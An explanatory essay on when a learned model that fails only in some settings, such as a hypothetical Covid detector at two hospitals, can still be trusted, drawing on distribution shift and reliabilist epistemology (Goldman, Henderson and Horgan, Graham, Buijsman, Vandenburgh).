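# Local and global unreliability: when a learned model fails only in some settings, and whether its outputs can still be trusted

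## What it means for a model to fail only in some settings

A learned model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples. Developers supply examples with known answers, such as X-rays with diagnoses or emails that people have marked as spam, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its outputs match those answers. A model is locally unreliable when it has acceptable accuracy over the whole range of cases under consideration but makes too many errors in some identifiable settings, such as at one hospital, on one group of people, or at night. It is globally unreliable when it makes too many errors over that whole range. Engineers care about the difference because they may only need to restrict the use of a locally unreliable model, but they need to replace a globally unreliable one. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief, care because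 a user may have to decide whether to believe a particular output, possibly a correct one, from a model that fails in some settings.

### Accuracy as a weighted average

In both definitions, reliability is the share of a model's outputs that are correct over a stated range of cases, called the range of evaluation. The philosopher Vandenburgh uses the word in much the same way in *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023). Software engineers usually also specify a period of time and a set of operating conditions. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) argues that, as a result, two people can use the same chatbot model and meet failures at different rates, because one often enters inputs that trigger a fault and the other rarely does.

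The range usually mixes several deployment settings, a setting being the circumstances of use: the place, the people, the time and the kind of input. Overall accuracy is then the average of the accuracies in the separate settings, each weighted by how common the setting is. If a share w₁ of the cases comes from a setting where the model has accuracy a₁, a share w₂ from a setting where it has accuracy a₂, and so on, then

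overall accuracy = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + …

The weights add up to 1, and they can change while the program stays exactly as it was.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that recognises cats 95% of the time and dogs 85% of the time. The seller has promised a German customer 90% accuracy. One tester uses 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures and measures 94%. Another uses 100 cat pictures and 900 dog pictures and measures 86%. Both calculations are correct, but neither test set matches the mix in Germany, which has roughly four cats for every three dogs. On that mix the classifier scores 90.7%, so the seller has kept the promise.

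Weighting also means that rare failures barely affect the average, which is often appropriate. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure about once every 5,000 years. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. Giving rare failures so little weight may be less appropriate when they all occur in the same place.

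### Two hospitals

Vandenburgh imagines a Covid detector that reliably separates Covid patients from healthy people but mistakes SARS, an illness caused by a related virus, for Covid. The original example gives no figures, but suppose the detector flags 95% of Covid patients, 2% of healthy people and 90% of SARS patients. Suppose also that two hospitals with the same number of Covid patients use it, and that SARS is almost absent at hospital A but common at hospital B.

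| Per 1,000 patients | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Covid / healthy / SARS | 100 / 899 / 1 | 100 / 800 / 100 |
| Correct outputs | about 976 | 889 |
| Accuracy | 97.6% | 88.9% |
| Positive results | about 114 | 201 |
| Positive results that are right | 95 (83%) | 95 (47%) |
| Negative results that are right | 99.4% | 99.4% |

At B, for instance, the detector is correct for 95 of the Covid patients, 784 of the healthy people and 10 of the SARS patients. It has the same three error rates at both hospitals, and only the proportions of the three groups differ. That difference is enough to make a positive result a fairly good sign of Covid at the other hospital but slightly more likely to be wrong than right at B.

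The drop in accuracy from 97.6% to 88.9% understates the failure at B, where most positive results are wrong. A program that answered "no Covid" for everyone would be more accurate, scoring 90% at either hospital. Vandenburgh makes the general point with a disease that 2% of patients have, where any model that rarely detects it will be right nearly all the time, whether or not its outputs have anything to do with the disease. The detector fails at B only in its positive results, since its negative results are as good there as at A.

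Pooling the results from 99 hospitals like A and one like B, all the same size, gives an overall accuracy of about 97.5%, a tenth of a percentage point below A's own. Someone who reads only the pooled figure cannot tell that hospital B exists.

### What a test score guarantees

The detector's developers could miss the problem even if they were careful. *Reliability in Machine Learning*, by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, describes the usual procedure, in which developers split their labelled examples into training data, which they use to pick a model, and test data, which they hold back to estimate its accuracy. The split matters because a flexible model can fit accidental patterns in its training examples (overfitting), and its score on those examples then overstates its accuracy on new cases. If the test cases are a random sample and nobody has used them to choose the model, its score on them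 is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy on further cases from the same source.

A model's test score can be a very good estimate of its true accuracy. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the score on N test cases differs from the true accuracy by more than d is at most 2e^(−2Nd²). For 10,000 cases and a gap of two percentage points, that chance is less than one in a thousand.

But "true accuracy" here means accuracy on the mix of cases that supplied the test data. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives conditions sufficient for inferring it from a test score: the test data are independent of the model, the cases are drawn independently from the same distribution, and there are enough of them. Applying the score to another population also requires assuming that performance is stable across the two populations. Ten thousand X-rays drawn at random from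 hospital A would meet all the conditions for a sound estimate. They would include about ten SARS patients, and the score would be close to 97.6%, which is correct for hospital A but not guaranteed to hold at hospital B.

The mix of cases can change easily, as happened with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that was long the standard test for image classifiers. In 2019 Recht and colleagues rebuilt it, following the original method of collection as closely as they could. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, well-known models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, although their ranking stayed the same. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the two sets of pictures came about. They did not think years of competition had tuned the models to the old test, because the gap was smaller for the newer and more accurate models. If they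 are right, the mix of cases can change enough to matter even when people try to reproduce it, and a hospital in another city has not tried to.

Distribution shift is a difference between the mix of cases a model was trained or tested on and the mix it is used on. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large general-purpose models, distinguishes three main kinds. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for any given input does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. In a label shift, the proportions of the right answers change, but the inputs that go with each answer look as they did before. In a concept shift, the relation between input and answer changes. Grote and colleagues give the example of Covid,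 where many early symptoms lost their predictive value when the virus mutated.

The move from hospital A to hospital B shows that a real shift need not fit a single category. If SARS counts as a separate answer, this is a label shift. If the only answers are "Covid" and "no Covid", their proportions stay the same, since a tenth of the patients have Covid at both hospitals, and the type of shift depends on the X-rays. If an expert could tell the two diseases apart from the images, the right answer for each image stays the same and this is a covariate shift. If the images are ambiguous, the same image is weaker evidence of Covid at B than at A, so this is a concept shift. The distinction matters in practice because a better detector could cope with a covariate shift, but no detector can extract information that an image doesn't contain. A shift can also expose a shortcut, a feature that was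 correlated with the right answer in the training data but is not what the developers wanted the model to detect.

### The range decides what counts as local

Suppose the hospitals require 95% accuracy. Whether the detector meets that standard depends on which images are counted. Across all possible images, it is almost always wrong. Nearly all of them are static, and most of the rest do not show a chest, but the detector still outputs "Covid" or "no Covid", and neither answer is right for a picture with no patient in it. Across its intended use, the patients of the hundred hospitals, it is 97.5% accurate and passes, but at hospital B alone it fails.

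Whether a model is locally or globally unreliable therefore depends on the range of evaluation. A health authority that runs all hundred hospitals can correctly call the detector locally unreliable, while the director of hospital B, who evaluates it only there, can correctly call it globally unreliable.

Settings can also be defined more narrowly than by hospital. The detector gets 90% of SARS patients wrong at A as well, but A has very few of them, so the failure is tied to SARS rather than to the hospital. But someone could take this further and group exactly the cases that a model gets wrong, call them a setting, and report an accuracy of zero. Every imperfect model would then be locally unreliable, and the term would be useless. The definition therefore requires identifiable settings, which can be picked out by something other than the model's errors, such as a ward, a diagnosis or a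 make of scanner. This still leaves many legitimate ways to define settings.

### Believing a single output

Epistemologists know the problem of the range from process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified when a reliable process produced it. Alvin Goldman gave the theory its classic form in 1979, observing that guesswork and wishful thinking produce a great many errors while perception and memory mostly do not. On the most common understanding, according to Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, a process is reliable if it yields a high ratio of true to false beliefs in some relevant domain of situations. How high, Goldman thought, has no exact answer, because the ordinary concept of justification is itself vague. The theory carries over to models easily. A doctor who simply believes the detector will be right as often as the detector is, over whatever situations are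 the relevant ones. (Philosophers also speak of "global" and "local" reliabilism, but they mean something else by it. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism*, the global kind assesses the general process behind a belief, and the local kind assesses the particular belief in its particular circumstances.)

To measure how reliable a process is, we must first specify the process and the situations it operates in. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) describe Smith, who looks out of a window, sees a maple tree and believes that there is a maple near the house. That chain of events happened once, and only a repeatable type of process has an error rate. But the event belongs to many types, such as seeing, perceiving, identifying a tree, judging by the shape of a leaf, and forming a belief in the daytime. These types differ widely in reliability,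 and Conee and Feldman argue that until reliabilists state which one counts, their theory can't determine whether Smith's belief, or any other, is justified. A type that is too broad groups well-founded beliefs with poorly founded ones. A type so narrow that it contains only one belief has a success rate of 100% if the belief is true and 0% if it is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no widely accepted solution to this problem.

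With a model's output one can put figures on the difficulty. Take a positive result at hospital B for a patient who does in fact have Covid. Each of these descriptions fits it:

| Type of output | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Any output, all hundred hospitals | 97.5% |
| Any output at hospital B | 88.9% |
| A positive output, all hundred hospitals | 83% |
| A positive output at hospital B | 47% |
| A positive output for a patient with Covid | 100% |

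Three questions about this result are easy to confuse: whether it is probably right, whether the doctor is justified in believing it, and whether the doctor knows that the patient has Covid.

For someone who knows only that a result is positive and comes from hospital B, the result is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. Whether the doctor is justified in believing it is less clear. A process reliabilist's answer depends on which row of the table counts. Evidentialists, the main rivals of reliabilism, look at the doctor's evidence instead, and a doctor who has read an honest report of 97.6% accuracy and heard nothing about SARS arguably has good evidence for trusting the detector. Beddor notes that most philosophers allow that a justified belief can be false. Knowledge requires more than a justified true belief. Vandenburgh denies that the doctor knows, because the belief is not safe,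 which means it could easily have been false given how the doctor formed it. The patient could easily have been one of the many with SARS.

Vandenburgh holds that the problem in such local cases is the nearby chance of error, which prevents knowledge, rather than the reliability of the process as a whole. On the invented figures, this understates the problem at hospital B, where most positive results are wrong. A doctor there who learned how common SARS is would have to stop believing positive results, but could go on believing negative ones, which make up about 80% of the detector's output at B and are right 99.4% of the time.

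## How wide a range of cases a model must get right: the global and the local view

Across the hundred hospitals, 83% of the Covid detector's positive results are right, but at hospital B only 47% are. A process reliabilist has to decide which cases count when judging whether a doctor is justified in believing a positive result. On the global view, a way of forming beliefs must work over a wide range of cases before it can justify any belief. On the local view, it only has to work in cases like the one at hand. Goldman's 1986 account of knowledge combined both kinds of reliability, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*, but most of the later debate has been about which one justification needs.

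### Athena and Fortuna

Henderson and Horgan (2006), in *Transglobal Reliabilism*, defend a very wide range of cases. They imagine two people in a district full of fake barns, façades that look real from the road. By chance, every real barn in the district is yellow and nothing else there is. Athena has years of experience with barns and judges by their general appearance, so the façades keep fooling her. Fortuna saw her first barn yesterday. It was yellow, and she now takes every yellow building to be a barn.

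Suppose the district has 10 barns and 90 façades. Athena believes that all 100 are barns and is right about 10. Fortuna believes that the 10 yellow ones are barns and is right about all of them. If justification depended on reliability in the district, Fortuna's beliefs would be justified and Athena's would not. Henderson and Horgan think the reverse is true. Fortuna's rule will keep working for any building she might come across as long as she stays in the district, so her record is not a short lucky streak, like ten heads in a row from a fair coin.

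Henderson and Horgan conclude that justification requires transglobal reliability, meaning reliability across a wide range of global environments. A global environment is a whole world that a believer might live in, together with all the paths the believer might take through it. The relevant environments are, roughly, those in which someone could have experiences like ours. Athena's trained perception is reliable in many of them, and the district is an unlucky exception. Fortuna's rule fails almost everywhere outside the district.

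Judging reliability over a wide range of cases also helps with an older puzzle, which Graham describes in *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40*. Norma walks around a park and forms true beliefs about what she sees. Vicki has exactly the same experiences, but she is in a vat while a computer feeds her illusions, and nearly everything she believes about her surroundings is false. If only Vicki's own world counts, her perception is unreliable and those beliefs are unjustified, although she responds to her experience just as Norma does. If the range covers many worlds, Vicki's perception is as reliable as Norma's, and her beliefs are equally justified.

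The philosopher Jack Lyons gives an arithmetic example that also counts against narrow ranges. Someone works out m × n by adding m and n. For positive whole numbers, the sum equals the product only when (m − 1)(n − 1) = 1, so only for 2 × 2. With numbers from 1 to 10, the method gets one multiplication in a hundred right. Lyons considers the answer "4" as unjustified as the wrong answers, and it is hard to disagree. But anyone who narrowed the range to that single multiplication would have to call the method perfectly reliable there.

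In *Risk sensitive animal knowledge*, Henderson and Horgan (2013) attribute the difference between Athena and Fortuna to modulational control, the processes that adjust a belief-forming habit in response to information about its risks. When a person, a dog or a monkey is trained to recognise some kind of thing, the skill becomes automatically sensitive to signs of the risks met during training. Athena's skill at recognising barns developed this way over years, whereas Fortuna's rule comes from a single barn, with no mistakes to learn from.

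A drawback of the theory is that nobody can measure transglobal reliability. An average over the hundred hospitals can be weighted by the number of patients at each, but there are infinitely many possible environments and no agreed way to weight them. Henderson and Horgan accept this, and deny that "most possible environments" has any quantitative meaning. What counts as "a wide range" is therefore a matter of judgement, and no trial could measure the Covid detector's transglobal reliability.

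### Normal conditions

Graham thinks the argument conflates two faults, working only locally and working by accident. Fortuna's rule has both, so we cannot tell from her case which one deprives her of justification. By contrast, some birds recognise a mate just by the colour of its beak. This works where the birds live but would fail in many other environments. Its local success is not an accident, however, and Graham argues that such perception confers justification without being transglobally reliable.

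Graham explains what makes success accidental using an account of functions that goes back to the philosopher Larry Wright. Today's hearts exist partly because earlier hearts pumped blood, so pumping blood is the heart's function, while the rhythmic noise it makes is a side effect. Similarly, a belief-forming process can have the function of reliably producing true beliefs if it exists now because it did so in the past. Its normal conditions are those in which it acquired that function. A process can acquire a function through natural selection or trial-and-error learning, so the account is not restricted to inborn abilities.

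Graham's version improves on an earlier attempt to set the range of cases. In 1986 Goldman proposed measuring reliability in "normal worlds", those that fit our general beliefs about the actual world. He gave the idea up two years later, partly because it was unclear whose beliefs counted, and which ones. He also came to accept a counterexample about people in another world who detect their surroundings by clairvoyance waves, much as we do by light. Their beliefs seem justified even though clairvoyance would not work in any world we would call normal. Graham's version can handle this case because normal conditions for clairvoyants are the ones in which their clairvoyance developed, whatever anyone else believes.

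Graham takes seriously the difficulty of explaining why success in normal conditions should justify a belief formed outside them. He compares it to carrying foreign money, since Scottish banknotes will buy coffee in Glasgow but not in a New Jersey café. Some reliabilists, including Lyons, therefore deny that Vicki's beliefs are justified, but grant that she is rational to hold them. Graham instead divides warrant (another word for justification) into grades. A belief has the lowest grade if the process behind it is working as it did when it acquired its function, wherever the believer is. The second grade requires that the believer is also in normal conditions, so that the belief is likely to be true. The third is for beliefs that are true because these conditions are met, and the fourth is for beliefs that could not easily have been false. Vicki's beliefs reach only the lowest grade. The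 banknote comparison seems to count even more against the transglobal theory, since a patient at hospital B gains nothing from a test's success in worlds that do not exist.

Henderson and Horgan reply to Graham that modulational control explains the reliability of perception better than evolutionary history does. They think it is reasonable to wait for such control, which takes time to develop because people have to learn their own capacities and weaknesses.

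The disagreement is clearest for someone who is neither Athena nor Fortuna, such as a girl who grows up in the district and learns, through years of correction, that yellow buildings are barns. By Graham's standard, learning seems to have given her rule its function, and the district is its normal environment, so her beliefs there are justified. Henderson and Horgan would presumably ask whether she would notice if the rule stopped working. Trained models resemble this girl. A classifier trained on photographs from the district may well learn to identify barns by their yellow color, and training will have selected that rule because it worked. But if nobody updates the model after this period of correction, any continuing control has to come from its users and developers.

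### An argument from learned models

Buijsman, in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, uses models to argue for the local view. Someone sits at a computer and cannot see the picture that a program is analysing. The program outputs "dog", and the person believes that the picture contains a dog. Is the belief justified? The argument runs as follows:

1. Over all the inputs it could receive, virtually every learned model is unreliable.
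2. People can still form justified beliefs by believing what a model outputs.
3. If reliabilism is true, the reliability that matters for those beliefs must therefore be reliability over a smaller range.

Buijsman sees nothing special about believing a model rather than a person or one's own eyes, and so extends the conclusion to every way of forming beliefs.

Nearly all possible images are static, as with the Covid detector, and that would be enough to support the first premise. But Buijsman also wants to show that realistic pictures cause errors, and cites an experiment in which Alcorn and colleagues (2019) showed an image classifier vehicles in many poses. It recognised a school bus and a motor scooter in their usual poses with 100% confidence. But it classified a scooter doing a wheelie as a parachute, an overturned school bus as a snowplough and an overturned fire truck as a bobsled.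 It misclassified 97% of the poses overall. Models can also fail when circumstances change over time. When the pandemic began, shoppers suddenly wanted hand gel and face masks, and programs that had forecast demand well became highly inaccurate. Fraud detectors had learned to treat sudden purchases of garden equipment as suspicious, but such purchases no longer were.

The 97% figure counts every pose equally, but most fire trucks are the right way up. Suppose 99% of the vehicles a classifier is given are in the usual pose, where it makes no mistakes, and the other 1% are in random poses, where it is right 3% of the time. Its accuracy is then 99.03%. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a classifier's reliability depends on the range, which is what Buijsman needs, but much weaker evidence that the classifier would do badly on a road. The experiment is also limited to the models of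 2019.

Buijsman supports the second premise by pointing out that the same kinds of vision model help to steer self-driving cars, which do rather well on highways, and that a simple model can estimate house prices better than people can. The house-price model does better only on the types of house in its training data, and does worse than people on other types. A sceptic could still reject the premise and say that nobody is justified in simply believing a model. That would be a lot to give up, because many people now get information this way.

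We can also reach the conclusion without the second premise. If all possible images count equally, a program that outputs "static" for every image is right almost every time, yet it is useless. A range of cases over which this program is almost always right cannot be the one that matters for justification, whether or not anyone has ever gained a justified belief from a model.

Defenders of the global view could still ignore static and upside-down fire trucks and count only the inputs that a model typically receives. Buijsman thinks even that range is too wide, citing Buolamwini and Gebru's (2018) tests of commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. Accuracy was around 99% for lighter-skinned men and fell to 65.3% for the worst-served group, on a task where guessing would score about 50%. None of the faces were unusual, and the programs were meant for everyone. If half the faces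 came from each of these groups, such a program would be right about 82% of the time. If 82% is too low, the global view implies that a user who believes a correct output about a lighter-skinned man is unjustified, although the program is almost never wrong about faces like his. Buijsman finds it plausible that this user is justified, since developers had trained the programs mainly on such faces and their success there was no accident.

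The user is less obviously justified if they cannot see the face, as in the case of the dog, because they get the same word on the screen whether the program is working in its best group or its worst. Buijsman accepts that the user can still be justified, because on a reliabilist theory a belief can be justified by facts that the believer has no access to. Evidentialists would disagree, and so might some reliabilists.

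### Describing the process more finely

Someone could grant all of this and still judge reliability over a process's whole range, by defining the process more narrowly. "Believing the classifier" would be unreliable over its full range, but "believing the classifier about upright vehicles" would be a separate process that is reliable over all of its own range. Narrowing the process gives the same success rate as narrowing the range, since both count the same cases. They differ in whether there is a principled way to arrive at the narrow process. Philosophers have proposed several ways of sorting processes into types, in answer to the generality problem that Conee and Feldman raised, and Buijsman checks whether any of the main ones would separate upright trucks from overturned ones.

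Most of them would not, because they look at what goes on in the believer:

- Juan Comesaña's solution sorts beliefs by the evidence behind them. The user's evidence is always the same, namely that the program gave a certain output.
- Erik Olsson and Martin Jönsson rely on the descriptions people naturally give. Jönsson's experiments found that people say someone is seeing, hearing or speculating, and seldom mention the conditions. With a model, they would most likely say that the user believes it "because the AI says so".
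- Lyons counts two events as the same type if they follow the same steps with the same parameters, and a parameter has to make a difference to the processing. The pose of a truck that the user can't see makes no difference to the user's thinking.

James Beebe's proposal is the exception. Beebe admits any factor F that is statistically relevant, which means that the chance of a true belief changes when F is taken into account:

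P(true | process and F) ≠ P(true | process).

The right type is then the broadest one that no relevant factor divides further. By this test, upright and overturned trucks fall into different types. But Dutant and Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, argue that the types go on dividing until each contains only true beliefs or only false ones. Suppose someone multiplies positive whole numbers by adding them, which gives the right answer only for 2 × 2. With numbers up to a million, the method is right once in a trillion multiplications. With numbers up to a thousand it is right once in a million, and with numbers up to ten, once in a hundred. Each limit changes the probability and is therefore relevant, so the division ends only when 2 × 2 has a type of its own, with a success rate of 100%. Every true belief would then count as justified, which would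 make the notion of justification redundant.

The objection works against a rule that includes every relevant factor. A rule that includes only some of them might avoid it, though Buijsman doubts that anyone can find one. But a theory that narrows the range also needs such a rule, because it has to specify which similarities between cases count. Statisticians have the same problem when they choose a reference group, the cases whose error rate they apply to a particular output.

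### Similar contents and similar inputs

Buijsman's own rule starts with the content of the belief. If the program outputs "hammer", the relevant cases are those where it outputs "hammer" and those where it should have. Content matters because a model can be more reliable for some labels than for others. Buijsman cites Wong and colleagues, who found that image classifiers were good at recognizing teapots, cats and hammers but particularly bad at recognizing screens and printers.

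From these cases Buijsman keeps the ones whose inputs are close enough to the actual input. The program's accuracy on a white man's face depends mainly on how it does with the faces of other white men, and its accuracy on an African-American woman's face depends on how it does with faces like hers. Changes to the input have to be plausible, so a face with a third eye does not count. As an example of a distance measure, Buijsman gives one that Wachter and colleagues used in 2017:

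distance(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

Here x and x′ are two inputs, and k runs over their features, such as the pixels of an image or the age and income on a loan application. MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which is the median of how far each person's value is from the median value. Dividing by it stops features with large numbers from dominating the distance. If the deviation is 10 years for age and €15,000 for income, two applicants who differ by 5 years and €30,000 are 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 apart.

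Finally, the program's reliability over the selected cases must not be accidental. To judge this, Buijsman follows Graham and looks at how the process was formed, which for a model means how it was trained.

The rule handles several of the examples well. If each number in 2 × 2 can change by at most one, the range contains nine multiplications, and adding gives the right answer only for 2 × 2, so the answer "4" is unjustified. A red barn is only slightly different from a yellow one, so Fortuna's range includes red barns that she would miss, which makes her unreliable under the rule. For a young bird that recognises its parent by a red spot on the beak, the range includes beaks of a slightly different shape but not green spots, because a green spot is not a plausible change.

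Athena's case is harder. Her range is not tied to the district, so a few façades barely affect it. But if the district were large and varied enough to fill her whole range, Buijsman would have to say that she is unjustified there, though not to blame. Henderson and Horgan devised the case to avoid that result. Buijsman accepts it for very large districts and asks for ranges that are "reasonably large, but not too large", but gives no figure, and the exact size matters. Within a small enough radius around a lighter-skinned man's face, the gender classifier is about 99% accurate, and as the radius grows to include the whole population, accuracy falls to the average. At some radius the user's belief stops being justified, although nothing about the user, the face or the program has changed.

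The choice of distance is just as open. The formula works for loan applications, but if it compares images pixel by pixel, shifting a photograph slightly can put it further from the original than a picture of something else. The formula is also undefined when more than half of the inputs have the same value for a feature, such as a corner pixel that is black in most X-rays, because it divides by the median deviation, which is then zero. These faults can be fixed, but each time someone has to decide what counts as similar, and a company selling the model would have an interest in the outcome.

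Philosophers who build their theories on similarity have found the same freedom useful. *Reliabilism and Defeat* (2025) treats reliabilism in general as the view that a belief's justification depends on whether similar beliefs are, or would be, true. By treating similarity flexibly, the paper can explain how new information takes a justification away, which critics had thought reliabilists could not do. But the resulting theory is too generous to someone who learns excellent evidence for an otherwise unjustified belief and then ignores it. The paper concludes that reliabilism needs a structural revision, which would mean that a better distance measure is not enough.

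Buijsman leaves a full account of accidental success to future work, and training alone seems unable to supply one. Training would make the yellow-barn classifier's success in its district no accident, even though yellow is a shortcut. Buijsman's distance measure would probably still expose the shortcut, since red barns are close to yellow ones, but training would then play no part in exposing it. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, raises the opposite problem. Buijsman uses it to argue that designers' intentions cannot fix the range, because it proved good at tasks its designers had probably not intended, and users were surely justified in relying on it there. But if success is accidental unless training aimed at it, those abilities are side effects, like the noise of the heart. To keep both claims, Buijsman needs another way to tell a lucky by-product from a dependable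 one.

### The two views at hospitals A and B

On Henderson and Horgan's global view, we should assess the doctor's whole way of forming beliefs, of which the detector is only a part. A doctor who trusts any device that worked on yesterday's patient is like Fortuna, even at hospital A, where 97.6% of the outputs are right. Another doctor asks where a device was tested and keeps track of results that turn out to be wrong, a habit that would serve well in many kinds of hospital. If this second doctor moves to B and has not yet had time to notice the SARS patients, they are like Athena, justified in believing positive results that are wrong more often than right. This seems a fair judgement of the doctor, but it does not help a hospital director decide whether to use the detector at B. The director needs the figure for B.

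Graham's normal conditions come closer to what the director needs. If the developers trained the detector at hospitals like A, then conditions at A are normal for it and conditions at B are not. A doctor's belief in a positive result could have the higher grade of warrant at A, but only the lowest at B. But Buijsman notes that training data can miss cases that everyone would call normal. Hospital B normally sees SARS patients, and if the detector gets them wrong, most people would blame the data and not the hospital.

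Under Buijsman's rule about contents, the cases to count for a positive result are all the positive results and the Covid patients whom the detector missed. At A there are about 119 such cases per thousand patients, of which 95 are correct, or 80%. At B there are about 206, of which 95 are correct, or 46%. These percentages are slightly lower than the shares of positive results that are correct, 83% and 47%, because they also count the five missed patients at each hospital. It is debatable whether those five belong in the count. They matter for how good the detector is at finding Covid, but a doctor who already has a positive result learns nothing from them about whether it is correct.

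The rule about similar inputs causes more difficulty. Suppose an expert could tell Covid from SARS on the X-rays, and the distance measure separates them as well as the expert does. For a Covid patient at B, the similar inputs are the X-rays of other Covid patients, and the detector classifies 95% of them correctly. For a SARS patient with a positive result, the similar inputs are the X-rays of other SARS patients with positive results, and the detector is wrong about all of them. A doctor who sees only the word "positive" would be justified in believing the Covid patient's result but not the SARS patient's. The doctor would therefore be justified in almost exactly the cases where the result is true, which was the objection to Beebe.

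Now suppose that one particular X-ray is equally common among Covid patients and SARS patients and never occurs in healthy people. At A there are a hundred Covid patients for every SARS patient, so a patient with this X-ray has Covid 99% of the time. At B the two diseases are equally common, so such a patient has Covid half the time. But the distance between two identical images is zero, so a range that depends only on the image has to be the same at both hospitals. Buijsman could count the local rate of SARS as one of the input's features, but that would bring back the circumstances of use, which the distance measure was meant to leave out. The change still seems worthwhile, because a doctor at B can look up how common SARS is there, while the detector receives only the X-ray.

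## The view that a correct output can still be too lucky to count as knowledge

Vandenburgh denies that a doctor at hospital B knows a patient has Covid even when the positive result is correct, because for every 95 Covid patients who test positive there, 90 SARS patients do too. If that is right, even the detector's correct outputs don't give doctors knowledge in a setting where it is unreliable, although it remains reliable across the hundred hospitals.

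The argument relies on the distinction between knowledge and justified true belief, which Edmund Gettier made famous in 1963. In an example that goes back to Bertrand Russell, someone sees that a clock shows 8:14 and concludes that this is the time. The person is right and has no reason to doubt the clock, but it stopped long ago. Most philosophers would say that this person does not know the time. The patient at hospital B really is ill, but the luck there is different because nothing has broken. The closest philosophical precedent for that case is an example about barns.

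### Henry and the barn façades

In Goldman's *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (1976), a man called Henry drives through the countryside with his son, naming the things they pass, including a barn. The barn is real, and Henry has excellent eyesight and time for a careful look. Most people would say he knows it is a barn. Goldman then adds that Henry has just entered a district full of papier-mâché façades, which travellers invariably mistake for barns. Henry hasn't come across one yet, unlike Henderson and Horgan's Athena, who is repeatedly fooled by them. Goldman expected readers to withdraw the claim that Henry knows, although his belief is still true and his evidence hasn't changed.

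Goldman's explanation is that a person knows something only if they can tell it apart from the relevant alternatives. Henry can't tell a barn from a façade at that distance. He couldn't in an ordinary district either, but there the possibility of a façade was too remote to matter.

Goldman leaves open how many façades there must be, and how near, for the possibility of one to be relevant. He asks whether it would still be relevant if the only façades were in Sweden, or if a single one had once stood there. He is inclined to think that the word "know" is too vague to settle the matter, and that psychology determines which alternatives a speaker takes seriously. People tend to take an alternative seriously if it is likely or if somebody has just mentioned it. On this view, if one of two colleagues had just come from the SARS ward, they could disagree about whether the doctor at B knows without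 either of them misusing the word.

### Safety

Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard proposed a more definite condition. A person knows something only if the belief is safe, meaning that the person could not easily have believed it falsely. In symbols, with w for the actual situation, p for what the person believes and M for the method used:

the belief is safe if p is true in every situation w′ where d(w, w′) < ε and the person believes p by method M.

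Here d measures how different two situations are, and ε is the largest difference at which they still count as close. Situations in which the person doesn't form the belief don't affect its safety. For example, a negative result from the detector for this patient would be irrelevant, because the doctor would not then have believed that the patient had Covid.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* compares the three philosophers' versions of the condition. Sosa and Williamson allow no false belief in any close situation. Pritchard allows none in the very closest situations but tolerates a few in those slightly further out. They also differ about whether errors on other subjects count. Suppose Henry points and thinks "that is a barn". That building could not have been a façade, so his belief isn't false in any close situation, and a condition that covers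 only this belief can't explain why he fails to know. Williamson and Pritchard therefore also count what Henry would have believed about the next building.

The same problem comes up at hospital B. If the patient caught Covid from a spouse and has been nowhere near anyone with SARS, the patient could not easily have had SARS. To show that the doctor's belief is unsafe, we then have to count the results of other patients, whom the doctor could just as easily have been treating.

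Sven Bernecker has objected that this wider condition, called global method safety, is too strict, partly because the same method can support a precise belief that is unsafe and a vaguer belief that is safe. The detector provides an example, since coronaviruses cause both Covid and SARS. A doctor at B who concludes from a positive result only that the patient has one of these two infections will be right for 185 of 201 patients, or 92%. It would be strange if this cautious conclusion didn't count as knowledge because the same detector also leads people into mistakes about which coronavirus it is. A defender could reply that only equally precise beliefs are similar enough to count, but that requires a rule for similarity, and Buijsman's attempt shows how hard such a rule is to state.

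### When is an error close?

Safety is useful for judging a model only if we can tell which errors are close. Vandenburgh rejects a pixel-by-pixel comparison of X-rays, partly because it exaggerates small shifts in a patient's position. It can also make remote possibilities look close. Suppose a hacker replaces a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of a Covid patient's. The distance between the two images is zero, but in most hospitals such a swap is a remote possibility.

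Vandenburgh's alternative is to treat the patient as a random draw from the local population. A possibility is then close if its probability, given the detector's output, is above some threshold. On the figures used so far, a patient with a positive result has these chances of being in each group:

| Patient's actual condition | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Covid | 83% | 47% |
| SARS | 1% | 45% |
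| Healthy | 16% | 8% |

Suppose the threshold is 20%. At B the probability of SARS is well above that, so every positive result there is unsafe, including the 95 correct ones. At A neither kind of error reaches the threshold, so a doctor who correctly believes a positive result can know that the patient has Covid. But if the threshold is 10%, the doctor at A can't know this either, because 16% of positive results there come from healthy people.

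Vandenburgh gives no figure for the highest chance of error that knowledge allows, but an example in *A Causal Safety Criterion for Knowledge* suggests that it is at least about 20%. In that example, an eyewitness who is right about 80% of the time can give people knowledge of who caused a crash. A threshold between 20% and 45% would separate the two hospitals as Vandenburgh wants, but it is a generous standard, because many people would hesitate to say they know something when they have a one in five chance of being wrong.

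The choice of population matters even more than the threshold. If we pool the positive results from all hundred hospitals, only 1.6% come from SARS patients, so SARS is no longer a close possibility and the doctor at B knows after all. Vandenburgh sees the same ambiguity in the barn case, where façades are rare in the world but common in the district. He prefers the local figure because it matches what an observer would find by sampling the surroundings.

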